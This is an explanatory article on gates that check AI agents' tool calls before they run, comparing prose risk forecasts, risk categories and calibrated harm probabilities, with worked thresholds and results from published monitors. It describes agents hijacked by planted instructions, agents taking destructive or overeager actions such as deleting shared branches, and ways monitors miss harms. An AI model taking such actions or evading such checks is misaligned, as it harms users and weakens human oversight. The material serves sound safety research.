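# Prose risk forecasts and calibrated probabilities as checks on AI agents' actions

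## How an AI agent's action is checked before it runs

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text) connected to tools with which it can act. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, defines an agent similarly, as an AI system with tools for running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. An agent's actions can delete data, expose secrets or spend money, so developers check them before they run. The check, often a second language model, examines a proposed action and forecasts what harm it could do. In published designs, the forecast may be a description in ordinary words, a category such as "high risk", or a number such as a probability of harm.

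### Between the proposal and the action

A language model produces only text, so to act, it writes a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its inputs. For example, the tool might be a command line and the input a command to delete a file. Software around the model reads the message, runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then writes its next step.

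A gate is a check that runs after an agent proposes an action and before the action is carried out. It allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a person. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes how software frameworks for agents support gates by providing a hook, a piece of code that runs before every tool call. The call waits until the hook returns a decision. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has such a hook, and so do Cursor and LangChain. The hook is part of the software around the model, so even if an attacker gets the model to request a deletion by hiding instructions in a web page, the request still has to pass the gate.

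Many actions need no forecast because the agent takes them inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Codex would once have asked the user to approve the other 720, but a reviewer model handled them instead, approving 713 and denying 7. Claude Code also uses an automated check to review tool calls by default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

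A system can also forecast an action's outcome without gating the action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, distinguish two ways of using the output of a world model, a model that predicts what state an action will lead to. In the advisory arrangement, the agent reads the prediction and may change its action or proceed anyway. In the binding arrangement, the only one of the two that is a gate in the sense used here, a function turns the prediction into a verdict, and a blocked action goes back for revision.

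### One deletion, three forecasts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a codebase, and it can exist on a programmer's own machine, on the team's shared server, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic wants this blocked because the request was vague, the deletion was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

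A gate could put its forecast for this command in any of three formats. The wording and the figures below are invented for illustration.

- Prose: "The command deletes 14 branches on the shared server, and some may hold colleagues' work that exists nowhere else. The user asked only for old branches to be cleaned up and may have meant the copies on their own machine."
- Category: "High."
- Probability and cost: "The probability that someone loses work they still need is 0.15, and redoing that work would cost about $4,000."

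The prose forecast describes what the action may lead to and why that would be harmful, but "may" could mean a chance of one in a hundred or one in two. The category combines likelihood and severity in a single word. The 0.15 is a harm probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a defined harmful outcome is if the action goes ahead. It is meaningful only because the forecast first defines the outcome (someone loses work they still need), which also lets people check later whether it occurred. Multiplying 0.15 by $4,000 gives an expected cost of $600.

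In practice, gates often use risk scores, which are weaker than probabilities. A score only has to rise with risk, so a score of 72 out of 100 doesn't necessarily mean a 72% chance of harm. The score alone isn't enough to tell how often actions with that score turn out badly.

### Every gate ends in a choice

Whatever format a risk assessment takes, an action such as a delete command either runs or does not. The reviewer model's instructions in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) require it to choose exactly one of three options (execute, ask a human, refuse) and give its reason in one short sentence. The guard in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) also returns one of three verdicts: pass, block, or feedback for correcting the call. A prose forecast therefore cannot control whether an action runs until a person or program has converted it into a rule, a category or a number.

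In *SAFETY SENTRY*, the reviewer model makes the conversion using its own judgement and written guidance. Under that guidance, it should ask a person when, for example, an action has an irreversible, high-impact effect or the chain of authorization is unclear. The branch deletion seems to meet both conditions, but the model still has to judge whether they apply.

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to convert prose forecasts into risk scores for agents that operate a computer. A world model first describes the short-term and long-term consequences of a candidate action in natural language. It then lists the written safety policies that those consequences would violate, with explanations. A fixed rule converts this list into one number for the overall severity of the risk, and the action is eligible to run only if that number does not exceed a threshold.

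OpenAI's first reviewer for Codex had to produce all three formats. The code change that introduced it in March 2026, *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, required a level (low, medium or high), a risk score from 0 to 100, and a written rationale with supporting evidence. The software used only the score to decide, approving an action if the score was below 80 and denying it otherwise. The level and the rationale went into a message recording the decision. If the review timed out or failed, the software filled in a score of 100. The code does not connect the threshold of 80 to any frequency of harm.

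A risk category can also determine whether an action runs. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a reviewer that can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorized them sufficiently. If the branch deletion is labeled high-risk, somebody still has to judge whether "clean up old branches" authorizes deleting branches on a server that other people use.

### Counting the errors

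A gate can fail by blocking a harmless action (a false alarm) or by letting a harmful one through (a missed harm). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through. Lowering the threshold on a harm probability catches more harms but also causes more false alarms.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 would do harm. This proportion is hypothetical, but harmful actions are probably not much more common in ordinary use. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, and many irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, are fine.

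Suppose also that a forecaster gives 20 of the 1,000 actions a harm probability of 0.30, and 6 of those are harmful. It gives 100 actions a probability of 0.03, and 3 of those are harmful. The remaining 880 get 0.001, and 1 of them is harmful. The table compares two thresholds with a gate that never blocks. Accuracy is the share of the 1,000 actions that the gate correctly blocked or allowed.

| Gate | Actions blocked | Harms caught | Missed harms | False alarms | Accuracy |
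|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never blocks | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Blocks at 0.30 or above | 20 | 6 | 4 | 14 | 98.2% |
| Blocks at 0.03 or above | 120 | 9 | 1 | 111 | 88.8% |

Of the three gates, the one that never blocks is 99% accurate but catches no harmful actions. The one that catches nine out of ten harmful actions has the lowest accuracy, because accuracy counts a needless interruption and a destroyed database as one error each. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same point about rare events in general. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues tested seven prediction models on recorded agent runs and found that accuracy could stay fairly high while the models missed many of the risky cases, because most records were harmless.

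Ordinary traffic contains so few dangerous actions that a reviewer that approved all 720 requests in the Codex snapshot would have agreed with the actual reviewer 99% of the time. Trębacz and colleagues therefore measured safety separately, on sets that included synthetic dangerous cases. Their reviewer denied 90.3% of the synthetic cases in which an agent was overeager and missed the other 9.7%.

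Forecasts are calibrated when events given probability *p* happen in a fraction *p* of cases. The invented forecaster in the table is close to calibrated, since 6 of the 20 actions it rated 0.30 were harmful, as were 3 of the 100 it rated 0.03. Discrimination, a separate quality, is how well the forecasts rank harmful actions above harmless ones, whatever scale the numbers are on.

A forecaster can have either quality without the other. One that gave every action a probability of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 actions but useless to a gate, because no threshold could separate one action from another. A forecaster that replaced 0.30, 0.03 and 0.001 with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would rank the actions as well as the original, and with adjusted thresholds it could reproduce every row of the table. But an operator who treated its numbers as real probabilities and blocked every action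 with at least a 10% chance of harm would block all 1,000, rather than the 20 blocked under the original forecasts.

Good discrimination is still no guarantee of a usable gate when harms are rare. Let π be the share of actions that are harmful, T the share of harmful actions that the gate blocks, and F its false-alarm rate. The fraction of blocked actions that really are harmful, which statisticians call precision, is then

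πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

For the gate that blocks at 0.03, π is 0.01, T is 0.9 and F is 111/990, or about 0.112. Its precision is therefore 0.075, which means roughly twelve false alarms for each harm caught. If half the actions were harmful, the same gate with the same T and F would have a precision of about 0.89.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect on detectors that look for signs of attack in the records of agents' finished sessions. These detectors don't gate actions, but the same arithmetic applies to checks that do. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it would score a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen clean one about 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the mix of clean sessions moved its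 precision (the share of alerts that were true) between 0.039 and 0.117. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none varied that share. Precision in such tests is a poor guide to how many alerts would be false in use.

### Three jobs for a forecast

A forecast can do more than trigger the decision. After a block, the agent needs to find another way to do its task, and a person may have to review the case.

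Of the seven actions that the reviewer denied in the Codex snapshot, four led to a safer alternative that let the work continue, and three ended with the agent stopping to ask the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the agent receives the reviewer's rationale and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise must stop and ask. From the two sentences of prose about the branch deletion, the agent could work out revisions such as deleting only the local copies or showing the user the list of 14 first. It could not work these out from "high" or 0.15 alone. But a number makes it easier than prose does to measure how far a revision lowers the risk, since the gate can forecast the revised command too.

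*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses a guard that gives the agent written feedback without rating how serious the problem is. The feedback template states that severity is not specified, and the agent must decide whether to refuse the task or propose a new tool call, which the guard then checks again.

The system informs a person when revision fails or the gate cannot resolve the case. In *GuardianAgentBench*, the system permanently blocks an agent that has used up its retries and alerts a human, passing on the full interaction history and all the feedback so far. That person has to understand what could go wrong in this case, and may also have to decide whether to handle it before others in the queue.

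One system can use different formats for these jobs. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a gate for agents that operate mobile phones. A trained model gives each proposed tap or keystroke a risk score between 0 and 1, and the action runs if the score is at or below a threshold. If the score is higher, a second model explains the danger in writing, names the type of harm, and recommends asking the user to confirm, having the agent reconsider, or aborting. Other designs, like *SAFEPRED*, start with words and derive the number from them. The formats therefore need to be compared separately on how reliable a threshold they give a gate, how well they lead an agent to a safer action, and how well they help a reviewer judge the case correctly.

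## The case for describing foreseen harms in words

Designers who favour prose forecasts argue that an agent can do harm in more ways than anyone can list in advance. Someone has to define a harmful outcome before its probability can be estimated, but a language model that describes where an action may lead can identify a harm that nobody listed. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to install a newer graphics driver to train a model. The update looks harmless, but a lighting tool that someone set up earlier on the same computer can't run with the new driver. A gate can catch this only by connecting the update with the earlier work.

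Examples of harm are also scarce, and a model needs many past actions with known results before its probabilities are trustworthy. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, call the large-scale collection of risky phone actions "practically infeasible due to technical, ethical, and legal constraints". For their gate, which checks agents that operate phones, they collected a small set by hand and had a language model invent 10 safe and 10 unsafe actions for each of 100 popular apps. SafePred, which Chen and colleagues built for agents that operate computers, relies instead on what large language models have already learned about how web pages and devices respond to actions.

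Finally, a prose forecast can include how the action would cause the harm, which gives the agent a good idea of what to change.

### How SafePred gets from a description to a verdict

Chen and colleagues motivate their design with a case they observed. An agent is setting up Python for a software project, and its instructions don't mention a virtual environment (a separate installation that doesn't affect the rest of the computer). The agent may change the system's own Python version to get the code running. In the short term, this looks like a harmless upgrade. But package managers and critical services depend on the old version, and repairing the damage can mean reinstalling the system. Chen and colleagues expect the upgrade to pass a "reactive" gate, their term for one that judges an action only by the current state.

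SafePred needs written policies before it can check anything. A language model extracts them from safety documents and merges duplicates. The designers add a general policy that every action must serve the user's task, to cover long-term risks that no specific policy mentions.

The world model is a language model with a long prompt. For each proposed action, it receives a text version of the current screen, the action, the user's task, the policies, up to seven recent steps, and the agent's current plan. It first writes a short-term prediction of what will visibly change on the screen. It then writes a long-term prediction of whether the action advances or stalls the task, and whether it creates obstacles that nobody can undo. For the Python upgrade, the short-term prediction would be a new version number, and the long-term one should include the broken package manager. The model doesn't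 simulate the future screen by screen, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable when the environment can change or an attacker can interfere.

The world model then lists and explains the policy violations it expects. A hand-written rule turns the list into a risk score, which the gate compares with its threshold (0.7 in the published cases). If the score exceeds the threshold, the world model writes guidance that names the violated policy, describes what will happen if the action goes ahead, and suggests an alternative. The software adds the guidance to the agent's prompt, and the agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a fixed number of attempts.

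In one published case, an agent was about to run a script with administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would type the literal word "password" at the password prompt. The guidance was to run the command and leave the prompt to the user, and the agent then stopped and waited. In another case, the agent had found a real security hole in a web application but was going to type the repaired line over the old code, which would have broken the file. The guidance identified the lines to remove, and the second attempt worked. A score alone probably could not have led to either correction.

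### The number inside the prose gate

The score is much cruder than the text around it. In the four worked cases, an agent that obeys an instruction planted in a document and starts to email a stranger gets 0.8, and so does an agent that keeps clicking the same bookmark button. No threshold could therefore have blocked the email and allowed the extra click. The guessed password and the botched repair also get 0.8, and all four corrected actions get 0.0, so any threshold from 0 to just under 0.8 would have produced the same eight verdicts.

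Chen and colleagues give no formula for the rule, but its only input is the list of violated policies, which does not include how likely each violation is. The score is the same whether the world model lists a policy because a violation is remotely possible or because it is certain. In practice, the gate's threshold is how likely a violation has to seem before the world model lists the policy, and an operator can neither read nor set that threshold.

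Chen and colleagues also do not check how often actions with a score of 0.8 turn out badly, though they acknowledge that predictive gates depend on the "accuracy and calibration" of their predictions. They trained a smaller world model, SafePred-8B, to imitate the outputs of larger ones, including the risk score. The smaller model may therefore have learned to reproduce the number itself, which would make it even harder to tell what 0.8 means.

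*CORA*, the gate for phone agents, uses the opposite order: its written diagnosis comes only after a trained score has stopped the action.

### What SafePred's results support

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. In OS-Harm, agents work in desktop programs, where they may encounter planted instructions or cause harm through their own poor decisions. WASP plants malicious instructions in pages on GitHub and Reddit. The agent was always GPT-4o, and a language model judged whether each run complied with the safety policies. The table gives compliance and task success in percent. HarmonyGuard is a reactive gate that checks the agent's output against policies and sends back corrective feedback.

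| Protection | OS-Harm: compliance | OS-Harm: success | WASP: compliance | WASP: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| General safety prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| Policies in the prompt | 92.0 | 17.0 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred did best in every column. Its headline gain in task performance, 21.4 percentage points over HarmonyGuard, was measured on WASP. The two prompt-based defences made agents safer but less successful. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of useful feedback. That explanation fits the argument that a gate should explain what is wrong.

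The results are weaker evidence for words over numbers, since HarmonyGuard also gives feedback and no method in the table uses a probability. Chen and colleagues also compared verdicts on single steps from recorded WASP runs, where SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred's false-alarm rate was 4.5%, compared with 2.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a model that only classifies text against a policy. SafePred's advantage in judging actions was so small that most of the gain in task success probably came from its guidance.

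Delayed harm is the reason for predicting at all, but the evidence on it is thin. Chen and colleagues class every WASP attack as a short-term risk and only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. An agent with no gate already complied in 41 of those 44 tasks, and with SafePred it complied in all 44. The paper gives SafePred a success rate of 35.0% on these tasks, but that is the figure for all of OS-Harm. The other reported figures imply that SafePred succeeded in 11 of the 44, compared with 10 for the agent with no gate.

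Chen and colleagues ran ablations on the same tasks, removing one part of the system at a time. When they removed the long-term prediction, compliance fell to about 93%, the same as with no gate. Compliance stayed at 100% without the written risk guidance, but successes fell to 7. These results fit what advocates of prose would expect, which is that foresight improves safety and explanation helps the agent finish its work. But each difference is four tasks at most, and Zhao and colleagues later found that predictions of this kind do not always make agents safer.

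SafePred-8B provides some support for the claim that prose forecasters need little training data. It learned from about 1,500 examples and reached 94.0% compliance on OS-Harm, although success was only 23.0%. Those examples also came from OS-Harm, so the result is little evidence of how the model would do on unfamiliar tasks. Checking every action with the large world model raised the average time per task from 79 to 233 seconds, about the same as with HarmonyGuard.

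### Training the forecast to improve the verdict

SafePred's large world models get no special training, and SafePred-8B is trained only to imitate them. Neither is rewarded for forecasts that lead to better safety judgments. Three other gates from 2026 also predict in words, and they differ in how closely they tie the prediction to the verdict.

SeerGuard's written forecasts have the weakest link to what the agent does. Its model describes the next screen, labels the action safe or unsafe, and gives a reason. An unsafe label ends the task, so the agent never gets to use the reason. Yu and colleagues trained the model on 148,000 examples to reproduce the right text and labels, with no separate reward for useful forecasts. Some of the labels are debatable. In one invented example, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt, and clicking the checkout button is labeled "unsafe".

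Their results also show that a model can get better at predicting screens without getting better at judging risk. They compared a general model with a version trained on how phone screens change but not on safety. That training raised the share of yes/no questions about the next screen that the model answered correctly from 70.2% to 71.4%. But its F1 score for spotting risky sessions, which combines precision with the share of risky sessions caught, fell from 0.667 to 0.594. SeerGuard's model, trained on both screen changes and safety, answered 76.2% of the questions correctly and had an F1 score of 0.723.

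*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) places its check on the server that supplies an agent's tools. A model predicts the state after a tool call, classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe, and lists tools to withhold at the next step. A state is critical when nothing has gone wrong yet but some action could cause a catastrophic failure. In the paper's example, an agent with administrator access would switch off the firewall, but when that tool is withheld, it configures specific ports instead. The forecast leads to a safer action by limiting the agent's choices, so the agent doesn't need an explanation.

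SafeMCP's model first learns to predict next states. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and is rewarded for the correct class and the correct list of tools. The reward has no term for the forecast's text, so it can shape the forecast only indirectly. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, the agent scored 0.19 on the harmful ones with the full training (lower is better), 0.26 without the first stage and 0.36 without the reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also describe a case in which the forecast did not account for an ambiguous result in a search for a guest, so the gate withheld nothing. A second check blocked the resulting email, which would have sent sensitive access records to the wrong person.

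Only JANUS explicitly trains the forecast for its effect on the safety judgment. Its model writes a summary *S* of what will probably happen next. It then reads the summary together with the session so far and returns a verdict of safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. During training, each summary earns the reward

(1 − λ) · Sim(*S*, *s*) + λ · *u*.

Here *s* is a summary of what happened next, and Sim measures how well the two texts agree. The usefulness term *u* is the average reward of several verdicts the model reaches after reading *S*, and it depends mainly on whether those verdicts are correct. The weight λ sets the balance between describing the future accurately and helping the verdict.

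Xiong and colleagues got the best balance with λ at 0.5. Attacks succeeded 7.2% of the time on average across three benchmarks, and the agent completed 68.0% of the harmless tasks on one of them. These figures were 14.5% and 35.1% with the similarity reward alone, and 12.9% and 39.2% with the usefulness reward alone. A forecast trained only to match the future can describe events that have no bearing on safety. If the model is rewarded only for correct verdicts, it can write any forecast that leads to them, even a false one.

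The forecast also mattered when the gate was running. Attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time when the trained model had to judge without writing a summary, and 5.2% of the time when it had a true summary of the future. These are the best figures so far for the view that a prose forecast improves a verdict. However, the training data came from simulated sessions, and GPT-5.5 wrote both the reference summaries and the safety labels, so the reward measures agreement with GPT-5.5's account of a simulation.

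### Vague words and how to score them

A forecast can correctly describe how a harm would happen and still be vague about how likely it is. In SafePred's password case, the text says that the same login failure has "a high probability", "will likely" happen, and is "almost certainly" the result. Readers attach different probabilities to such phrases. The agent doesn't need precise probabilities to revise its action, because a warning that it is about to guess a password is enough to make it stop. They are needed for setting a threshold, which has to separate remote dangers from probable ones.

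Chen and colleagues report that SafePred's main failures came from confusing signs of risk with harmless context. They warn that this can happen under an ambiguous policy even when the predicted state is accurate.

Prose forecasts are also hard to mark as right or wrong. A warning that colleagues may lose work could be reasonable even if nobody loses any. JANUS's similarity reward compares the text only with the future that occurred, so it can't measure whether the forecast gave the right weight to other possible futures.

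Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, solve this by scoring a text on the forecasts its reader makes. The reader studies the text, then assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the score is highest on average when the reader's probabilities match the true ones.

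If branch deletions like this one destroy work that someone needed 15% of the time, a reader who takes the forecast to mean 0.15 gets an average score of 0.15 × ln 0.15 + 0.85 × ln 0.85, or about −0.42. If the word "may" leads the reader to 0.5 instead, the average falls to −0.69, and at 0.01 it falls to −0.70. Vague wording therefore lowers the score by a measurable amount, which training can reduce.

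Band and colleagues used this score to train Llama 2 7B, a small language model. They first had it write many paragraphs on each topic. A second model merged these into one paragraph that stated each claim with a confidence based on how often it appeared, and the researchers trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly. They then used reinforcement learning to reward text that led a simulated reader to good probabilities. Human readers also made better calibrated forecasts from this model's text than from text by versions of Llama trained for factual accuracy, and they answered correctly about as often or more often. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science questions and to biographies, a task not used in training. Calibration was about as good as with GPT-4, even though GPT-4 has far more factual knowledge.

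The trained model often did this by putting numbers in its prose. One sample biography includes confidence levels of 75% for one claim, 50% for another and 90% for a third, along with the phrase "I am uncertain".

A forecast's effect can also change with its wording. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to measure that variation. They represent a hedged statement by the distribution of probabilities that different readers would take from it. The mean is the perceived confidence, and the width reflects how much the readers disagree. The researchers correct the mean with a curve fitted to past answers marked right or wrong. The system then looks up hedging phrases whose usual distribution is closest to the corrected one, and a language model rewrites the statement with them.

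Across three question-answering benchmarks and five model families, this improved calibration by up to 58% and a second measure, of how little the truth would surprise readers, by up to 66%. Yeh and colleagues used language models in place of human readers to build the list of phrases. They still describe calibration in language as "largely unsolved".

Neither method has been tested on harms from agents' actions. To work there, both would need a defined outcome, such as someone losing work they need, and a record of how often it occurred. Prose forecasts were meant to make up for the lack of such records. An operator who had the records could calibrate a probability directly and use the written forecast only to tell the agent what to change.

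## The case for probabilities and expected costs

If harm probabilities are calibrated, an operator can calculate the threshold above which a gate should block an action. The calculation needs only the cost of blocking a harmless action and the cost of letting a harm happen. SafePred's threshold of 0.7 and the threshold of 80 out of 100 in OpenAI's first Codex reviewer could not have been calculated this way, because the scores they apply to are not probabilities.

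### From two costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an action does harm. Suppose that blocking a harmless action costs B, in delay and repeated work, and that a harm costs L. If the gate allows the action, the expected cost is *p*L. If it blocks the action, it wastes B only when the action was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)B. Blocking is cheaper when *p*L > (1 − *p*)B, which rearranges to

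*p* > B / (B + L).

If blocking a harmless action costs $1 (B) and allowing a harmful one costs $2,000 (L), the threshold is 1/2,001, or about 0.05%. The gate should therefore block actions with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. Blocking 1,000 such actions would, on average, stop 999 harmless ones at a cost of $999 and prevent one $2,000 loss.

The rule can give a clear answer even when nobody knows the exact costs. The forecast for the branch deletion gave a 0.15 probability of losing work worth $4,000. Blocking therefore has the lower expected cost unless a needless block costs more than about $706. Checking which branches the user meant should cost far less.

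Conversely, any threshold on a probability implies a ratio between the two costs. If the Codex reviewer's score had been a probability, blocking at 80% would have meant treating a harm as only a quarter as bad as a needless block.

The case for probabilities depends on calibration, because a low threshold makes the gate sensitive to small errors in the forecasts. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove for a similar rule that a constant bias in the probabilities raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. At a threshold of 0.05%, the gate would block every action if the forecaster's probabilities were all 0.1 percentage points too high.

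DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured what language models do when nobody sets a threshold. They gave eight models decisions such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan, and told them how accurate a simple predictor had been in similar cases. Each model then chose whether to act on its own prediction or refer the case to a person. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to do either when the stated accuracy was 53%, and Llama 4 Maverick when it was 92%. The first figure makes sense if a mistake costs about twice as much as a referral, and the second if it costs about 12 times as much. For two other models the figure came out above 100%, which no cost ratio can justify. An operator who lets the model weigh the costs gets one of these ratios without choosing it.

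The arithmetic was easy to teach. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write out the expected cost before deciding. It then chose the option with the lowest expected cost in almost every test, including on a dataset it wasn't trained on. When they withheld the accuracy figure, the model made one up and was right only about 84% of the time. A gate can use ordinary software for the multiplication, but it still needs a good probability.

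### When asking a person pays

Suppose that asking a person costs R and that the person catches a share *q* of the harms and approves everything harmless. The expected cost of asking is R + *p*(1 − *q*)L, because some harms still get through. Asking beats allowing when

*p* > R / (*q*L).

Suppose R is $0.50, roughly the cost of a minute of somebody's time. The blog post *approval is not oversight*, by the software vendor Unless, reports that human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in a trial of Claude Code. If *q* is 0.136 and L is still $2,000, asking has a lower expected cost than allowing only when the probability of harm is above 0.18%. If the reviewer catches 89% of harms, that threshold falls to about 0.03%.

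Asking has a lower expected cost than blocking only when *p* < (B − R) / (B + (1 − *q*)L). The table combines the two conditions, with B set to $1.

| Share of harms the person catches | Asking beats allowing when *p* is | Asking beats blocking when *p* is | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | above 0.18% | below 0.03% | Allow up to 0.05%, block above that, never ask |
| 89% | above 0.03% | below 0.23% | Allow up to 0.03%, ask up to 0.23%, block above that |

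No action meets both conditions in the first row, because any action risky enough to be worth showing to the weaker reviewer is risky enough to block outright. At these prices, asking is the cheapest choice for some actions only if the reviewer catches at least slightly more than half of the harms. The result also depends on the cost of a needless block. If that cost is $10, asking even the weaker reviewer is the best choice for harm probabilities between about 0.18% and 0.55%.

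Published rules for escalation differ in whether they allow for a fallible helper. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the person's preference as the right answer, so *q* is in effect 1 and the threshold is R/L. That would be 0.025% here, about a seventh of the true break-even point for the weaker reviewer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) includes the helper's reliability. In its model, a small agent can hand a task to a stronger one, which succeeds with probability *q*, at a cost of γ. At the last step before answering, the agent should hand over if its own chance of success is below *q* − γ/L, so it should never ask a helper that is no more reliable than itself, however small γ is.

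Shaikh also shows why the comparison can change during a task. At earlier steps, the agent may do better to continue, because the next step could show whether it is on the right track. A gate can similarly gather more information before deciding whether to allow a deletion. Looking up when someone last changed each branch takes very little time, and the result may move the harm probability well above or below the threshold.

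### Small risks over many actions

A risk that is acceptable for one action may not be acceptable a thousand times over. If an agent takes 1,000 actions that each have a 0.05% chance of harm, and the harms are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 0.39.

Expected costs account for this because they can be summed across actions. The 1,000 actions have an expected cost of $1,000 in harm, about what it would cost to block them all. That sum is correct whether or not the harms are independent, but the 39% chance of any harm assumes that they are. If all 1,000 actions depend on the agent having read one instruction correctly, so that either all of them do harm or none does, the chance of any harm is only 0.05%, but the damage would be 1,000 times that of a single harmful action.

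An operator may still want to limit the chance that anything goes wrong in a whole run, and a threshold for single actions doesn't do that. To keep the chance of any harm in 1,000 independent actions below 1%, the average risk per action has to stay below about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to whole runs, combines the steps' risks with the same kind of formula. One severe step or several moderate ones that compound can make a run dangerous, so a check on the final answer alone can miss the danger.

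A gate that checks actions one at a time needs a record of the risk it has already allowed. It could give each run a risk budget and subtract each allowed action's probability of harm. This requires probabilities, because ten "low" labels or ten risk scores of 20 do not add up to a meaningful total.

### Estimating the probability from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability by counting what happened in an agent's earlier runs. An expert first chooses predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the situation. For a simulated household agent, these could be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "more than a set time has passed". Each combination of true and false values is a state, and the expert marks the dangerous ones. In this example, the dangerous state is a stove left on while the agent is out of the kitchen for too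 long.

The software then counts how often each state followed each other state in the recorded runs. The resulting proportions form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. In a chain for a task with a fork and a microwave, for example, the probability that the microwave turns on while the fork is outside it is 31/184, or about 17%. The software also adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that none gets a probability of zero just because it is missing from the recordings.

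While the agent works, the monitor looks up the current state and calculates the probability that the agent will never reach a dangerous state. Wang and colleagues call this probability P_safe. The monitor intervenes when P_safe is below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

In the stove example, the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. P_safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the monitor intervenes: the risk is 0.14, and the operator has permitted at most 0.1. Some invented transition probabilities show how a chain can produce such a figure. Suppose that an agent in the kitchen with the stove on switches it off 80% of the time and walks out 20% of the time. Once outside, it comes back in time in 35% of cases and stays away too long in the other 65%. If *h* is the probability of eventual danger from the kitchen and *g* the probability from outside, then

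*h* = 0.2*g* and *g* = 0.35*h* + 0.65,

which gives *h* ≈ 0.14 and *g* ≈ 0.70. P_safe is therefore 0.86 in the kitchen and 0.30 outside. With θ at 0.9 the monitor warns the agent before it leaves, and with θ at 0.7 only once it has gone.

ProbGuard uses a probability to decide when to intervene. In one mode, it only advises the agent, sending a written alert containing the safety rule, the current state, and the risky transition with its probability. In the other mode, it ends the run.

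Wang and colleagues tested the driving version in a simulator, on seven scenarios that end in a collision or a broken traffic law. They learned each chain from 30 recorded runs. The monitor warned before every violation, by up to 38.66 seconds. But that longest warning came with θ at 0.7, where the monitor also flagged every safe drive. With θ at 0.5 it flagged 75% of them. False alarms disappeared only at 0.3, where the warning came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios.

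Those results make it hard to treat the driving monitor's numbers as literal probabilities. In practice they work as risk scores between 0 and 1. Every safe drive included a moment when the chain put the chance of a violation above 30%. The researchers had chosen these drives because they were safe, so this doesn't prove that the chain overestimates risk, though they attribute part of the problem to errors in the learned model. A θ of 0.3 also means waiting until the chance of a violation exceeds 70%. That would minimize expected cost only if a collision cost less than half as much as a needless warning.

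In the household tests, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini carried out tasks from SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated chores with safety rules. Each chain again came from 30 runs. The table shows how much less work the agent completed in exchange for safety.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the run, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the run, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
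| Stop the run, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the run, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

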